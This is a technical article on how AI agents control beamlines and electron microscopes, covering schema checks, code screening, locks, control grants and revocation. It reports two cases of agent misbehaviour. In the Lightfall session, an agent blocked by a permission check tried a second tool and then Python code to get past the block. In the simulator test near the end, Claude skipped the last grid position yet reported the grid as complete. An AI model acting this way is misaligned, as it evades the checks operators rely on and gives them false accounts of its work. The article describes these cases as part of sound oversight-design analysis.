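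At Argonne National Laboratory's Advanced Photon Source, many kinds of agent reach the hardware through the same server. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes BAIT MCP, a small program that turns an agent's tool calls into Queue Server requests. Dozens of Argonne beamlines use the same format for their device and plan descriptions, so one version of BAIT can serve all of them.

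BAIT sends readings to the Queue Server as background tasks, so an agent can check a motor's position during a scan. Commands that change a device need the RunEngine, which runs only one operation at a time, so the Queue Server rejects them while a plan is running. Du and colleagues point out that this protection covers only commands that pass through the RunEngine, so an operator or another EPICS program can still move the same motor. BAIT has no approval step because its developers expect the harness to provide one. If it doesn't, the agent can move hardware without review.

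### Typed calls checked against a schema

A capability at beamline 5.3.1 can include a series of movements. Another design gives the model smaller operations, such as moving a microscope stage, and checks the parameters of every call. Each tool in this design has a *schema*, a formal description of its parameters, including their types, units and allowed values.

dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, built such a system for electron microscopes at Northwestern University. It has 30 tools. The schemas allow stage tilts between −80° and +80° and exposures between 0.001 and 60 seconds, for example. They also rule out unknown parameters and image regions that lie outside the image. The server checks each call before it contacts the microscope's software.

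In one test, the researchers told the agent to tilt the stage to 95°. The model produced a call with that value, and the server rejected it with a message that named the parameter and its limit. The agent then reported the problem and suggested a tilt within the range. Ordinary code caught this error, whereas in the manganese example the agent had to catch the error by comparing the request with the database. The code is more dependable because its result does not vary with the model or the wording of the request.

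The published tests used only a simulated microscope, so they show that the checks work in software but not how the system performs on a real instrument. All 120 tests that did not involve a language model passed. Of the 15 tests with Qwen2.5, a small model that runs on a local computer, between 12 and 15 passed, depending on the run. The failures occurred because the model sometimes put steps in the wrong order, which can happen even when each step is within its limits.

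Dos Reis and Dravid call their method "bounded execution" and explicitly distinguish it from safety. Their schemas do not replace hardware interlocks, a person's approval or a model of beam damage. A schema that allows one 60-second exposure also allows 20 in a row, which could destroy a fragile specimen.

The Northwestern server also provides six *skills*, written procedures that tell the model which tools to call and in what order. The model still makes each call itself, so it can depart from the procedure. At beamline 5.3.1, the code for each capability sets the order of its steps. Du and colleagues recommend setting the order in code for routine work. For example, they would give an agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen location instead of separate tools for the motors, shutter and detector.

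### Code written by the model

Ready-made operations are harder to provide for the ALS storage ring. Its control system has more than 230,000 named EPICS values, called *process variables*, and physicists often need an unusual combination of them for a measurement they may never repeat. An error can also affect everyone at the facility, because the ring supplies more than 40 beamlines and any interruption of the electron beam typically means at least 30 minutes of lost time.

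*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, an agent that writes programs for such measurements. The paper's main example involves undulators, magnetic devices that make the electrons emit X-rays. Operators adjust an undulator by changing the gap between its magnets, which can also disturb the electron beam. The researchers wanted to know if the beam's height depended on whether the gap was opening or closing, an effect called hysteresis.

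A single request described the whole experiment. The assistant had to find each undulator's largest and smallest gaps over the previous three days, then move it from the largest gap to the smallest and back, sampling the range at 30 points. After each movement, it had to wait 5 seconds and measure the beam size five times.

The assistant first wrote a plan that listed each stage and the data it needed. A separate agent then found the right process variables by searching a database of about 10,000 important ones and matching phrases such as "ID gap" to their EPICS names. Finally, the assistant wrote three programs, one to extract the gap limits from archived data, one to run the measurement and one to plot the results.

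Each program took three calls to a language model. The first produced an outline, the second defined the format of the results, and the third wrote the code. The researchers split the work because a single request for code could produce unreliable or overcomplicated programs. The assistant can use models on a local computer or commercial ones such as Claude and Gemini, but the paper does not name the model that wrote these programs.

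Before a program runs, other software checks its code for dangerous commands (*static analysis*), and a person can also review it. The program then runs in a container, an isolated software environment, with either read-only or read-and-write access to the control system. The ALS requires an operator to approve all write access. The undulator measurement took about an hour and found no significant hysteresis.

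Hellert and colleagues report that the assistant cut preparation time about a hundredfold, from several hours to a few minutes. The several hours are their estimate of how long an expert would typically need to write and debug the scripts, and they do not report a timed trial of an expert doing the same job. A hundredfold saving would mean, for example, that 3 minutes replaced 5 hours of work. A large saving is plausible for a task like this, but the exact factor is uncertain. Berkeley Lab's summary applies the hundredfold figure to "typical machine-physics use cases", although the paper gives it for one representative task.

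The 1-minute and 4-minute times from beamline 5.3.1 come from an actual comparison, but for a much simpler job. The two results therefore do not show that writing code saves more time than choosing from a menu.

### How Osprey screens the code

Osprey has changed considerably since the undulator measurement. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework with its own planner, which wrote out all the steps before any tool ran. *Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues) reports that by May 2026 the developers had replaced the planner with a general coding agent, Claude Code by default. They found that commercial agents were changing too quickly for a small team to keep up with its own. Seven US accelerator facilities have deployed Osprey, and each still controls its own safety checks and hardware connections.

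Osprey now checks model-written code in several stages, described in *Python Execution Service*. The first blocks commands that could hide what a program does, such as those that generate further code or start other programs. The second rejects commands that write to the control system if the program has read-only permission. While the program runs, Osprey intercepts its EPICS write commands and compares the values with a database of limits. It also stops any program that exceeds a time limit, 10 minutes by default, so an hour-long measurement in a single program would need a higher limit.

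Osprey's *Architecture Overview* lists the checks for a direct change to a single process variable in a slightly different order: first a switch that can disable all writing, then the limits, then a person's approval. The operator therefore has to consider only values within the limits.

Static analysis can affect whether a person sees the code. The earlier version, documented in Osprey's *Human Approval*, lets a facility require approval for all code, for none, or only for code that writes to the control system. With the last setting, no one would review a program if the analysis missed its write commands, so the facility needs a second barrier that does not depend on reading the code correctly.

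Du and colleagues suggest putting that barrier in the network. A dedicated EPICS gateway can make all process variables read-only for agents, except those a particular task needs to change. An agent cannot remove this restriction by writing different code, as long as the gateway is its only connection to the control system.

### What a fixed menu prevents and rules out

With a fixed menu, staff can test each operation before an agent uses it. This prevents errors such as GPT-4's misplaced voltage setting at Oak Ridge, and keeps the model from skipping a step within a routine or opening a shutter at the wrong moment. If something goes wrong, staff can examine code they already know.

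The disadvantage is that someone has to anticipate the experiment. If a user asks for something the capabilities at beamline 5.3.1 don't cover, the agent says so and may suggest an alternative. The undulator measurement would probably have failed this way, because physicists need such procedures too rarely to prepare them in advance. A simple change to a routine can cause the same problem. For example, `scan` cannot switch to smaller steps as soon as the signal rises, so someone has to write a new plan. Users of beamline 5.3.1 often write their own Python code for unusual experiments.

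A menu's limits depend on what its operations can do. The `scan` capability can combine different motors and detectors, so it covers many experiments that its developers never considered. A tool that performs only one finished procedure is easier to check but less useful. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for synchrotron beamlines, gives its agent even broader access by connecting it to the platform's panels, devices and plans through one common interface.

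Facilities can also use both designs. A model can write code for a new task, and people can add the code to the menu once they have tested it. At Argonne, an Osprey agent measures the quality of the accelerator's electron beam by running an existing program. The agent chooses the settings but does not write the measurement code, although Osprey would allow it to. Du and colleagues consider this more reliable wherever a tested routine exists. In another Argonne project, an agent worked out how to survey two years of faults in the instruments that measure the beam's position. After an expert checked the procedure, the team saved it as a skill for others to reuse.

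This seems the best arrangement for most instruments, but the evidence comes mainly from developers' experience. Neither Berkeley project ran the same experiment with both a fixed menu and model-written code, so there are no comparable error rates.

In either design, an agent can request a valid operation that is the wrong one. At Argonne's hard X-ray nanoprobe, a user asked an agent for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary visible in an image. The agent fitted the line *y* = −2045 − 0.58*x* to the boundary, chose the point *x* = 1000, *y* = −2624, and requested the scan with a single tool call. If it had mistaken a scratch for the boundary, the software could still have accepted its coordinates.

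The correction of the manganese request also rests on the assumption that the user named the right element. The agent kept the element and changed the energy, which is reasonable because beamline 5.3.1 cannot reach 25 keV. But silver has an absorption edge at about 25.5 keV, so the user may have given the right energy and the wrong element. In that case, the corrected scan would pass every check but measure the wrong element, unless the user noticed the mistake before approving the plan.

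## How does an agent ask for control, hold it and give it back?

A scan with the right element, energy and range can still ruin an experiment if a colleague is aligning the sample at the time. A laboratory therefore has to decide who may change the instrument and when, as well as check commands. Beamline staff have dealt with this for more than twenty years, because scientists on site, remote collaborators and automatic programs all need to move the same motors.

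### The parts of a control grant

A complete control grant has seven parts, and leaving out any one of them causes its own kind of trouble.

| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which client is acting, and for whom | Staff cannot tell an agent's commands from a person's, or block one client without blocking the rest |
| Scope | Which devices, operations and ranges the client may use | An agent that should only focus the image can also heat the sample |
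| Exclusivity | Whether other clients may issue state-changing calls meanwhile | Two clients move the same stage |
| Duration | When the grant ends | Permission for one afternoon still works that night |
| Renewal | How the holder shows that it is still running | A crashed agent blocks the instrument until its time runs out |
| Revocation | Who can end the grant early, and how quickly | A person sees a mistake but has to wait for the agent to finish |
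| Return | What the next client learns about the instrument's state | The next client works from positions that are out of date |

Several agent systems focus on limiting the commands an agent can issue. For example, AgentKerr's fixed policy limits values and pulse lengths, and Quailbot, an agent for scanning probe microscopes, blocks state-changing calls by default. But these limits do not stop two clients from issuing permitted commands at the same time.

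Du and colleagues recommend a common lock for every program that can change the instrument. The lock records its owner and scope, expires safely if the owner fails, and lets an operator revoke it. It should sit as close to the hardware as possible, at a point that agents, graphical interfaces, notebooks and scripts all share. A lock inside the harness can stop one agent from sending two commands at once, but it can't block a colleague's script. Argonne's accelerator already has a simple mechanism of this kind, in which certain process variables indicate that a program is modifying a piece of hardware and prevent new automated programs from starting on it.

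### Active clients, batons and observers

Since at least 2002, Blu-Ice, a control program for crystallography beamlines, has allowed only one copy of the program to control a beamline at a time. This copy is the active client, and all the others are passive (McPhillips, 2002, *The Active and Passive Blu-Ice Clients*). Blu-Ice can enforce this rule because all messages between the interfaces and the hardware pass through one server at each beamline, as SLAC's *Blu-Ice and the Distributed Control System* describes.

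In Blu-Ice, whether a person can take control also depends on where they are sitting. According to McPhillips's *Becoming the Active Client* (2002), a "local" user can take control only from the hutch, the shielded room that contains the sample, or from a console at the beamline. A "roaming" user can also take control from a remote console. The same distinction applies to staff. Passive clients, which don't have control, can still move a few motors.

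An agent's location is harder to define, because its model may run in a data centre, its harness on a laptop and its tool server beside the beamline. If the software classed the agent as local because of the tool server, it would give the agent the rights of someone who can look at the sample.

At Diamond Light Source, the UK's synchrotron, the right to operate a beamline is called the *baton*. Many people can have Diamond's acquisition software, GDA, open at once, but only the baton holder can run experiments. Staff release the baton at the start of a visit, according to Diamond Light Source's *Baton Panel*. Team members then pass it to one another or request it from the holder. If nobody has the baton, the next GDA client to open receives it automatically. This is convenient for people, but a monitoring agent that restarted a GDA client overnight could receive control without asking.

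People also forget to hand the baton over. If someone leaves while still holding it, the remaining users should restart the servers, according to a beamline guide from Diamond Light Source. This closes every client and gives the baton to the first person to open a new client. A grant of control that expired without a renewal signal would solve the problem with less disruption.

Holding the baton also doesn't guarantee that an experiment can start. Diamond Light Source's *Command Queue* says that if nothing seems to happen, baton holders should check whether the queue is paused or stopped. An agent would need to make the same check before concluding that a command had failed and sending it again.

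Diamond has a separate baton for programs, which is closer to what an agent needs. GDA shares some beamline hardware with a program called Hyperion, and two EPICS values, `REQUESTED_USER` and `CURRENT_USER`, determine which of them may use it. Hyperion starts only when its name appears in `REQUESTED_USER`, and it then writes its name into `CURRENT_USER`. To get the beamline back, someone enters another name in `REQUESTED_USER`. According to Diamond Light Source's *Special PVs*, Hyperion completes its current action before it gives up `CURRENT_USER`.

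Using separate values for requesting and holding control lets the next program wait until the first has finished. But the handover can't happen until Hyperion's current action ends, and it depends on Hyperion still working, so a person who sees the sample burning needs a faster way to stop the beam.

MXCuBE is another control program for crystallography. In the version that Oskarsson describes in *Remote Access*, the first user to log in gets control. Other members of the same research proposal become observers, who can watch but not operate anything. An observer can ask for control, and the holder accepts or refuses. People at the beamline can always take control through a special account. If the holder loses control for any reason, the queue pauses.

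This arrangement would need to change if an agent held control, because a person's request would go to the agent, and a language model would decide whether that person could have the beamline. The special account is a way around this, but it would be simpler not to let agents refuse.

MXCuBE also treats an absent holder differently from GDA. Its design document *User-based login details* specifies that when the user in control logs out, control goes to the next person to log in rather than to anyone already logged in. This prevents an observer from suddenly acquiring control, although the next person to log in might also only want to watch.

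Unlike these rules, LabVIEW, the software used for data acquisition at most ALS beamlines, can set a time limit on control. While one client is using a LabVIEW control panel, the server queues other requests until that client gives up control or its time runs out, according to NI's *Controlling an Application or Front Panel Remotely Using a Browser or LabVIEW*.

### Locks in the control software

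A baton in a graphical interface may not affect an agent that bypasses the interface. The Bluesky Queue Server therefore has its own lock, described in Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API*. The client that sets the lock chooses a key, gives a user name and can add a note. It can lock the queue, the environment in which plans run, or both. Other clients can still read the server's status, but their attempts to start or change anything fail, and the error message shows the name and note.

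In an example from the documentation, a beamline scientist locks the server before entering the hutch to change samples, then uses the key to run test plans without interference from automated agents or remote users. The scientist can share the key with a remote operator who needs to help.

According to Bluesky, the lock is not intended for access control. Anyone with the key can use it, and the client supplies the user name. A lock request can't specify an end time, and the lock stays in place when the server restarts. If an agent lost its key in a crash, people would need an emergency key, which exists only if the facility has set one up.

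The lock also leaves the current queue running, so the scientist in the example has to stop the queue separately. Otherwise, the next plan could move a motor while someone's hands are near it. Facilities rely on interlocks to protect people in the hutch, so the risk is mainly to the sample and equipment.

If an agent locked the environment, it could also prevent people from pausing its plan. The server rejects pause requests that don't include the key, and it accepts the emergency key only for unlocking, so an operator would have to unlock the environment before pausing the plan. Agents should therefore probably not hold the key themselves. A small program could hold it for them and always obey a person.

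Pausing can also take time. By default, the Queue Server lets a plan continue to its next checkpoint, a point from which it can safely resume. An immediate pause stops the plan sooner and returns it to the previous checkpoint. In both cases, a successful reply means only that the server has accepted the request, so the client has to keep checking the status until it reads "paused". Cutting off the agent, for example by stopping the bridge process that connects VISION-CC to Brookhaven's beamline, may leave the plan running.

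A similar uncertainty arises when an agent loses its connection and returns. The Queue Server guarantees to keep the result of a background task, such as a function or an uploaded script, for only 120 seconds after the task ends. An agent that asks later may receive the status "not found", even if the task moved a motor successfully. Du and colleagues recommend checking what happened before resubmitting any unanswered request. They also want services to keep lasting records of accepted operations to make this check possible.

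Staff can also withdraw an agent's permission to run one kind of plan without shutting it out completely. They do this by changing the Queue Server's lists of permitted plans and devices, which can be done during operation, as Bluesky's *Features and Configuration* explains. The lists restrict only what a user submits, so a permitted plan's own code can use any device, including those the user could not name as a parameter. Staff also have to keep agents from using the command that replaces the lists, or an agent could expand its own permissions.

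Tango also has locks that expire. A client can lock a device so that other clients can read its state but cannot write to it. The lock lasts 10 seconds by default, and Tango's client library renews it automatically until the client unlocks the device. If the client crashes, the renewals stop and the device soon becomes available. An administrator can also force the lock open. If an agent's language model gets stuck in a loop, however, the library may keep renewing the lock.

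SiLA 2, the laboratory instrument standard, has an optional lock with an identifier and a timeout. Clients must include the identifier in each protected request. If no valid request arrives before the timeout, the instrument unlocks itself. An agent that starts a long measurement has to keep making requests, or another client could gain access before the measurement ends.

EPICS has access rules instead of a lock. The rules can allow or refuse writes to a group of process variables based on the user, the computer and the values of other variables. A facility could use the last condition to let an agent's computer write only while a variable names the agent as the holder of control. In the traditional EPICS protocol, the client supplies its own user name, so the rules are better at preventing mistakes than deliberate misuse.

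### Lightfall

Lightfall, a beamline control platform that Berkeley Lab developers described in June 2026, gives outside agents a formal way to ask for access. It has been in testing since early 2026 at COSMIC-Scattering, a beamline at the Advanced Light Source. Lightfall's built-in agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

When Lightfall starts, it generates most of the agent's tools from the same descriptions that the graphical interface uses. These descriptions list the operations of each device, plan and panel, with their parameters and permitted ranges. If staff install a new panel, both people and the agent can use it without anyone writing a separate tool. Developers can also add tools by hand and limit them to certain beamlines or sessions.

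In Lightfall, the agent gains new functions automatically unless its permissions exclude them, whereas the agent at beamline 5.3.1 has only the capabilities a developer has added. Lightfall therefore relies more on permissions to limit what the agent can do.

The agent's permissions depend on a login token that Lightfall's sign-on service issues. The agent can set devices and abort plans with a staff member's token, but lacks those tools with an ordinary user's. It therefore cannot exceed the rights of the person it works for, but it does not automatically have fewer. A staff member who wants help with a single scan may give the agent access to much more than the scan requires.

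An outside agent, such as Claude Code on a scientist's laptop, must first obtain tokens. In the handshake that *Lightfall* describes, the agent sends its name and version to a running copy of Lightfall, which prompts the user to approve or refuse. If the user does not answer within a short time, Lightfall refuses automatically. If the user approves, Lightfall sends the agent the tokens for that user's session through a private reply channel. The agent can then use the same tools as the built-in agent, with the same restrictions and logbook entries.

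Automatic refusal is a good default, because a scientist who has left the room cannot approve an agent by accident. However, the agent supplies its own name, and the handshake as described does not verify it. The agent's authority also lasts for the whole Lightfall session, so an agent approved at 9 a.m. for a quick alignment could still act in the evening if the session remained open. The paper describes no renewal signal, no separate time limit for each agent and no lock that reserves the motors for one approved client, although Bluesky's RunEngine prevents two plans from running at once.

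The agent must also ask the operator a yes-or-no question in the chat before it aborts and resets a plan, or moves a motor further than a threshold chosen by the facility. The threshold applies to each move separately. If it were 5 millimetres, ten moves of 4 millimetres would carry a stage 40 millimetres without a question, unless a motor limit stopped it. Lightfall relies on device controllers and hardware interlocks to protect against damage and injury.

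On 19 May 2026, the team recorded the agent starting an autonomous scan on the real beamline. A scientist asked it to measure the current from a detector diode while rotating and translating the detector, moving each motor within a range of 0 to 5. The agent found Tsuchinoko, a separate program that steers experiments with a Gaussian process, and sent it the two ranges. The agent then started the scan and told the scientist where to watch the results. The first ten positions were almost random, and Tsuchinoko's predictions guided the rest.

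Once the scan had started, Tsuchinoko made the decisions, not the language model. The scientist's request had set the limits within which Tsuchinoko could move the detector. This kind of delegation works well because the scientist could understand and approve the whole range in advance. However, this was one successful session, and the paper gives no failure rate for such requests.

In a session on 4 May, a scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for moving samples between the entry chamber and the main chamber. When the agent later tried to rename a label, a permission check blocked the edit. The agent then tried to overwrite the panel file with another tool, and after that to run Python code. Lightfall blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped and asked the user what to do. The change was harmless, but the same persistence could let an agent keep moving a motor after its control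 was revoked, if the revocation blocked only one way of reaching the motor.

In the same session, the agent linked one of the panel's motor names to the wrong device without marking the choice as uncertain. The scientist noticed and corrected the mistake. Otherwise, someone authorized to move one motor could have moved a different one.

Lightfall's developers say they do not yet have an adversarially tested policy for when the agent can work unattended and when it should call for help. They are testing how the agent handles large moves and aborted plans when given prompts designed to mislead it. Until those results are available, the sessions at COSMIC-Scattering support using the agent with a cooperative scientist present, but provide little evidence about whether it can be left alone overnight.

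### Competing claims on one instrument

A facility first settles competing claims when it allocates beamtime, deciding which research team may use the beamline and when. Software can enforce the schedule. At the ESRF, remote users of MXCuBE can log in only if they have a scheduled experiment and the local session has authorised them, and they start as observers. The beamline's staff load their samples and set the options for passing control, according to ESRF's *Local Contact Guidelines for Remote Access*.

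During a team's hours, the baton or lock determines which client may act, and the queue sets the order of actions. At the end of a shift, a queue that continues after its owner has left could run into the next team's time, so the end of the beamtime should also end the agent's grant and stop its queue.

One sample cannot serve every experiment, even with a fair queue, because if one agent heats it, the material changes for every agent. A gentle measurement should usually come before one that damages the sample, even if the gentle one was requested later.

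Two experiments at NSLS-II avoided part of this problem by giving each beamline its own copy of the sample. In the first, described in *Self-driving Multimodal Studies at User Facilities* (2023), Maffettone, Campbell and colleagues cut in half a wafer coated with copper and titanium. The PDF beamline used X-ray diffraction to measure how the atoms were arranged, which took about 30 seconds per point. The BMM beamline measured X-ray absorption, which took about 7 minutes.

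The researchers let an agent at one beamline, the "monarch", choose some of the measurements at the other, the "subject". Every hour, the diffraction agent chose regions for BMM to examine. The design also worked in reverse, with the agent at BMM, the slower beamline, choosing diffraction measurements after each round. None of these agents used a language model. People could inspect the agents' decisions and add their own measurements to either queue.

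Maffettone and colleagues had also built an agent around a neural network trained on simulated data. Its predictions showed that the real sample differed too much from the training data, so they barred the agent from adding measurements to the queue. This is a useful precedent for revocation, since people can stop an agent from influencing the instrument and still read its analysis. The researchers concluded that a simple priority queue was not enough and proposed *adjudicators*, programs that would coordinate the agents and give people another place to intervene.

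The second experiment, in *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments*, had these adjudicators. It used two nearly identical films of aluminium, nickel and platinum. Each agent sent its requests to the adjudicator for a beamline, which people controlled. The adjudicator removed duplicate requests and passed only permitted measurements to the Queue Server. The agents had no access to the safety interlocks.

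In this experiment, a diffraction measurement took about 10 seconds and an absorption measurement about 10 minutes, so one badly chosen absorption point wasted as much time as 60 diffraction points would take. The researchers therefore let only the diffraction agent request measurements at either beamline. The absorption agent continued to analyse data and report its suggestions but could not add them to the queue.

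During the beamtime, the researchers found that the agents were choosing too many points near the edge of the wafer and neglecting other areas. Each request was safe and permitted, so neither the adjudicators nor the Queue Server rejected it, and a person had to notice that the measurements as a whole were poorly distributed. The researchers also collected a conventional grid of measurements.

In these experiments, people decided which agent could direct which beamline, and fixed rules determined everything else. The agents did not bargain over beamtime. This arrangement was probably enough because the agents worked for one research group with one aim. If two groups wanted to use the same sample for different purposes, they would have to agree on priorities before their agents started.

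The problem is harder at Argonne's accelerator, which has a few million control channels and no single queue. Du and colleagues report that Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same part of the machine. They say this has not been a problem in practice, because most of their agents only read data and the rest can change settings only within well-defined procedures. They expect to need explicit arbitration as agents gain autonomy and more of them run at once.

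### An illustration: a ten-minute grant

The following example is invented. At 14:00, a scientist gives an agent ten minutes to photograph particles in an electron microscope. The control server records this as grant 27. The agent may adjust the focus, take images and move the stage up to 50 micrometres from its starting position. It may not change the accelerating voltage. Other clients can only read, but the scientist can take over at any moment.

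The harness must send a renewal signal every minute. If a signal is more than 15 seconds late, the server ends the grant, stops the stage and deflects the electron beam away from the sample. The signals do not extend the grant beyond 14:10. If the agent crashed just after its 14:04 signal, the microscope would become available at 14:05:15 instead of at 14:10. The signal should come from the loop that runs the agent, because a separate background program might keep sending it after the agent had frozen.

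In this example, the agent keeps running throughout. At 14:04, the stage is at 112 micrometres, and the agent plans to move it 5 micrometres to the next particle. The scientist sees something interesting elsewhere and takes over. The server immediately starts rejecting new state-changing calls from the agent, lets a two-second exposure finish and waits until the stage's readback is steady. It then closes grant 27 and gives the scientist grant 28. She moves the stage 40 micrometres, to 152, doubles the magnification, refocuses and takes several images.

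She hands control back at 14:07. Three of the original ten minutes remain, but the takeover ended grant 27, so the agent needs a new one, grant 29. Every call carries its grant number, so the server can reject a command from 14:04 that was delayed on the network.

The agent's plan is also out of date. If the agent now moved the stage by 5 micrometres, the stage would end up at 157 instead of 117. Sending it directly to 117 would be better, but the magnification and focus would still be wrong, and the sample might have drifted.

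Before it resumes, the agent has to check which sample is in the microscope and read the stage's position and tilt from readbacks, not the last commanded values. It also reads the voltage, beam current, magnification, focus, detector and exposure time, looks for alarms, and confirms that no earlier command is still running. It learns from the scientist's log where she took images and how much electron exposure the sample received.

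The agent can take these readings before grant 29 begins because they do not affect the sample. It has to wait for the grant before taking a new image, because imaging exposes the sample to the beam. Once the grant begins, it takes one low-dose image and compares it with its last image from before the takeover to check that it has found the right particle and that the particle is undamaged. If the scientist has changed the voltage, the agent cannot change it back under this grant and has to ask her whether to continue at the new setting.

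## What have agents done on electron microscopes?

In Berkeley Lab's TEM Agent experiments, published in *npj Computational Materials* in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with more basic things than recovering from a takeover like the one in the example, which it never had to do. For instance, it had difficulty working out which part of the instrument the word "tilt" referred to. Newer models have since surpassed Sonnet 4.5.

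### Four servers and a short list of actions

The Berkeley team had already automated repetitive jobs, such as imaging large numbers of nanoparticles. In AZoM's *DOE Facility Automates Nanoscale Material Characterization Using Electron Microscopy* (2026), team leader Peter Ercius compares those programs to a factory line that broke down whenever something unexpected happened. The team kept the programs' functions but let Claude decide which to use and in what order.

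Claude reached the microscope, its detector and the stored data through four MCP servers. The microscope server let Claude read settings such as the accelerating voltage and change others, including the focus and stage position. This server also ran BEACON, a program that corrects the focus and lens distortions by Bayesian optimisation. A detector server operated the 4D Camera, which records a whole diffraction pattern at every position of the electron beam. The other two servers gave Claude access to records of past experiments in Crucible, which stores data from many of the laboratory's instruments, and Distiller, which handles data from the 4D Camera and can start processing jobs on a supercomputer.

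Wall and colleagues designed each tool so that misusing it would not damage the microscope or corrupt the records, although a call that did neither could still spoil an experiment.

### The tilt series

For the tomography run, Claude read the current settings and wrote a to-do list. At each angle, it called BEACON to focus on the central part of the image, which is faster than scanning the whole field and exposes less of the sample to the beam. It then recorded a 512-by-512-pixel image and tilted the stage to the next angle. At 10 microseconds per pixel, each image took about 2.6 seconds.

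The order matters because anything off the tilt axis moves when the stage tilts. A particle 1 micrometre above the axis shifts sideways by about 87 nanometres in the first 5° (1 micrometre × sin 5°). A particle 1 micrometre to one side of the axis rises or sinks by the same amount, which blurs it. The agent therefore has to refocus and recentre after each tilt and before it records, or the image for that angle will be blurred or show the wrong area. Recentring is easier once the image is sharp, but a large shift may need correcting first, or BEACON will focus on whatever has moved into the middle.

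The Berkeley run did not demonstrate recentring, though Wall and colleagues write that Claude could do it by measuring the shift between images and moving the stage. Recentring was less necessary because a person had already set the stage to the height at which the sample stays almost in place as it tilts. The images were also about 5.6 micrometres wide, so a shift of 87 nanometres would have been less than 2% of the width. In the team's separate focusing test, the image was 87 nanometres wide, so the same shift would have moved a central particle out of view.

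The series was also short, with five images between 0° and 20°, so even a good result is weak evidence about a full series. The team's instructions for Claude describe steps of 1° to 2°, and a series covering 140° in 2° steps has 71 images. An agent that completed each angle correctly 99% of the time would finish five angles without an error in about 95% of runs, but 71 angles in only 49%.

Software built for tomography already does much more. Technology Networks' *Researchers Capture Nanoparticles in 4D "Nanovideos"* describes a University of Illinois system that tracks the sample as it tilts, corrects for drift and completes a tilt series in less than a minute, which is fast enough to film nanoparticles changing shape in liquid.

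### "Tilt" and "rotation"

In its first attempt at tomography, Claude mistakenly changed the direction in which the beam scanned the sample instead of tilting the sample, according to The News International's *AI electron microscope*. The article's wording is unclear, but the researchers apparently explained the difference to Claude, and the run could then continue.

Changing the scan direction rotates the image, but the beam still passes through the sample at the same angle. A series of such images contains no new information about depth, so software cannot build a three-dimensional shape from it. Range checks would not have stopped the mistake, because every setting was valid. Claude received only brightness statistics, which barely change when an image rotates, so it had little chance of noticing the mistake, though a person comparing the images probably would have.

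Claude also could not have ruled out the wrong operation as pointless, because microscopists sometimes record a *rotation series*, a set of images taken with different scan directions, to remove scanning distortions. Claude recorded one in another Berkeley experiment. The microscope can also tilt the beam, so "tilt" by itself has at least two meanings.

Wall and colleagues report that Claude interpreted "tilt" and "rotation" inconsistently for different parameters. They gave it a short text that defined a tilt series as a change in the stage's "alpha" value, followed by focusing and imaging at each angle. This reduced the inconsistency without training the model, but they do not report how often the error occurred before or after.

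A tool's name and description can prevent some of these mistakes. `set_stage_tilt`, with a note that it physically tilts the sample and does not change the scan direction, is much harder to misread than `set_tilt`. The server could also return the measured stage angle with every image. If five images all came back with an angle of 0°, the error would be clear even to a model that could not see them.

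### Settings from past experiments

For the rotation series, the user asked what settings the project normally used. Claude searched Crucible for the project's earlier rotation series, summarised their settings in a table, applied them to the microscope and recorded the data. Claude could run only predefined searches, and Crucible checked the user's access rights.

The team also tried a harder experiment, in which software reconstructs an image from patterns of scattered electrons. The operator defocuses the beam so that it illuminates a small disc, then scans it in steps short enough for neighbouring discs to overlap. This method needs fewer electrons than conventional imaging, but most users are unfamiliar with the right settings.

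The researchers chose which experiments Claude should copy by directing it to successful scans from their own past work. Claude extracted typical settings from Distiller, including calibrations that earlier users had recorded only in free-form notes, which language models are well suited to reading. Some calibrations differ from the values the instrument displays. In this experiment, the microscope displayed the camera length, which sets the scale of the diffraction pattern, as 68 millimetres, but the true value was 92.

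Claude did not calculate the focus and step size itself. It called a tool that the team had written for this purpose, which works in three steps:

1. The spacing between detector pixels, expressed in the units of the diffraction pattern, was 0.0218 per ångström. Its inverse, about 45.9 ångströms, is the width of the box that contains the beam in the reconstruction.
2. The disc should fill about a third of that box, so its diameter *d* should be about 15.3 ångströms. A beam that converges at an angle α on each side spreads to *d* ≈ 2αΔ*f* when it is out of focus by a distance Δ*f*, so Δ*f* ≈ *d*/2α.
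3. For neighbouring discs to overlap by 85%, the beam should move by 15% of *d*, or about 2.3 ångströms.

The tool chose a defocus of 30.6 nanometres and a step of 2.2 ångströms. The defocus matches the formula if α is 25 milliradians, the angle in the focusing test. But Wall and colleagues give 20 milliradians for this experiment, which would require a defocus of about 38 nanometres. One of the published numbers may be a misprint, or the tool may have used an old angle. Either way, the effect would have been small, because the discs would still have overlapped by about 82%. An outdated value in a calculation tool is still a realistic problem for an agent, because the result looks reasonable and passes every range check.

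The scan covered 128 by 128 positions in about 0.7 seconds. After the session, the researchers reconstructed a gold nanoparticle from the data. They describe the result as high quality but do not compare it with data taken at an expert's settings. Claude also added notes on the experiment to Distiller. These notes can help later users, but an incorrect one could mislead both them and later agents.

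### A demonstration without a success rate

All of Wall and colleagues' experiments used one kind of sample, gold nanoparticles on a thin carbon film. They do not report the number of attempts, the failure rate or the running times, so the paper shows that Claude can do these tasks but not how often it succeeds. The Molecular Foundry's summary describes the tilt series as involving "minimal human supervision or errors", but no error count supports this. According to The News International, Berkeley Lab says turnaround fell from hours to minutes. That may well be true of finding old settings or processing data, but the paper contains no timed comparison.

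Claude often seemed to become more "creative" each time the researchers repeated a prompt, so a success rate would be especially useful here. They suggest storing common procedures in a file that the model reads at the start, or scoring its past sessions and giving it the scores as guidance.

### Simulated microscopes

Developers can repeat a test hundreds of times on a simulated microscope without using up instrument time or samples. Sanandiya, Bansal and Pattison built one with help from ChatGPT 5.2 and describe it in *LLM assistant for automated microscopy*. Their simulator tracks the stage position, tilt and imaging mode, and produces noisy images of artificial samples, including a gold nanoparticle. Pattison also worked on TEM Agent.

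The researchers connected Claude to this simulator through MCP and asked for a 5 by 5 grid of images spaced 3 micrometres apart. Claude correctly alternated between moving the stage and taking an image. But it consistently left out the last position and said in its summary that it had completed the grid, and the researchers do not know why.

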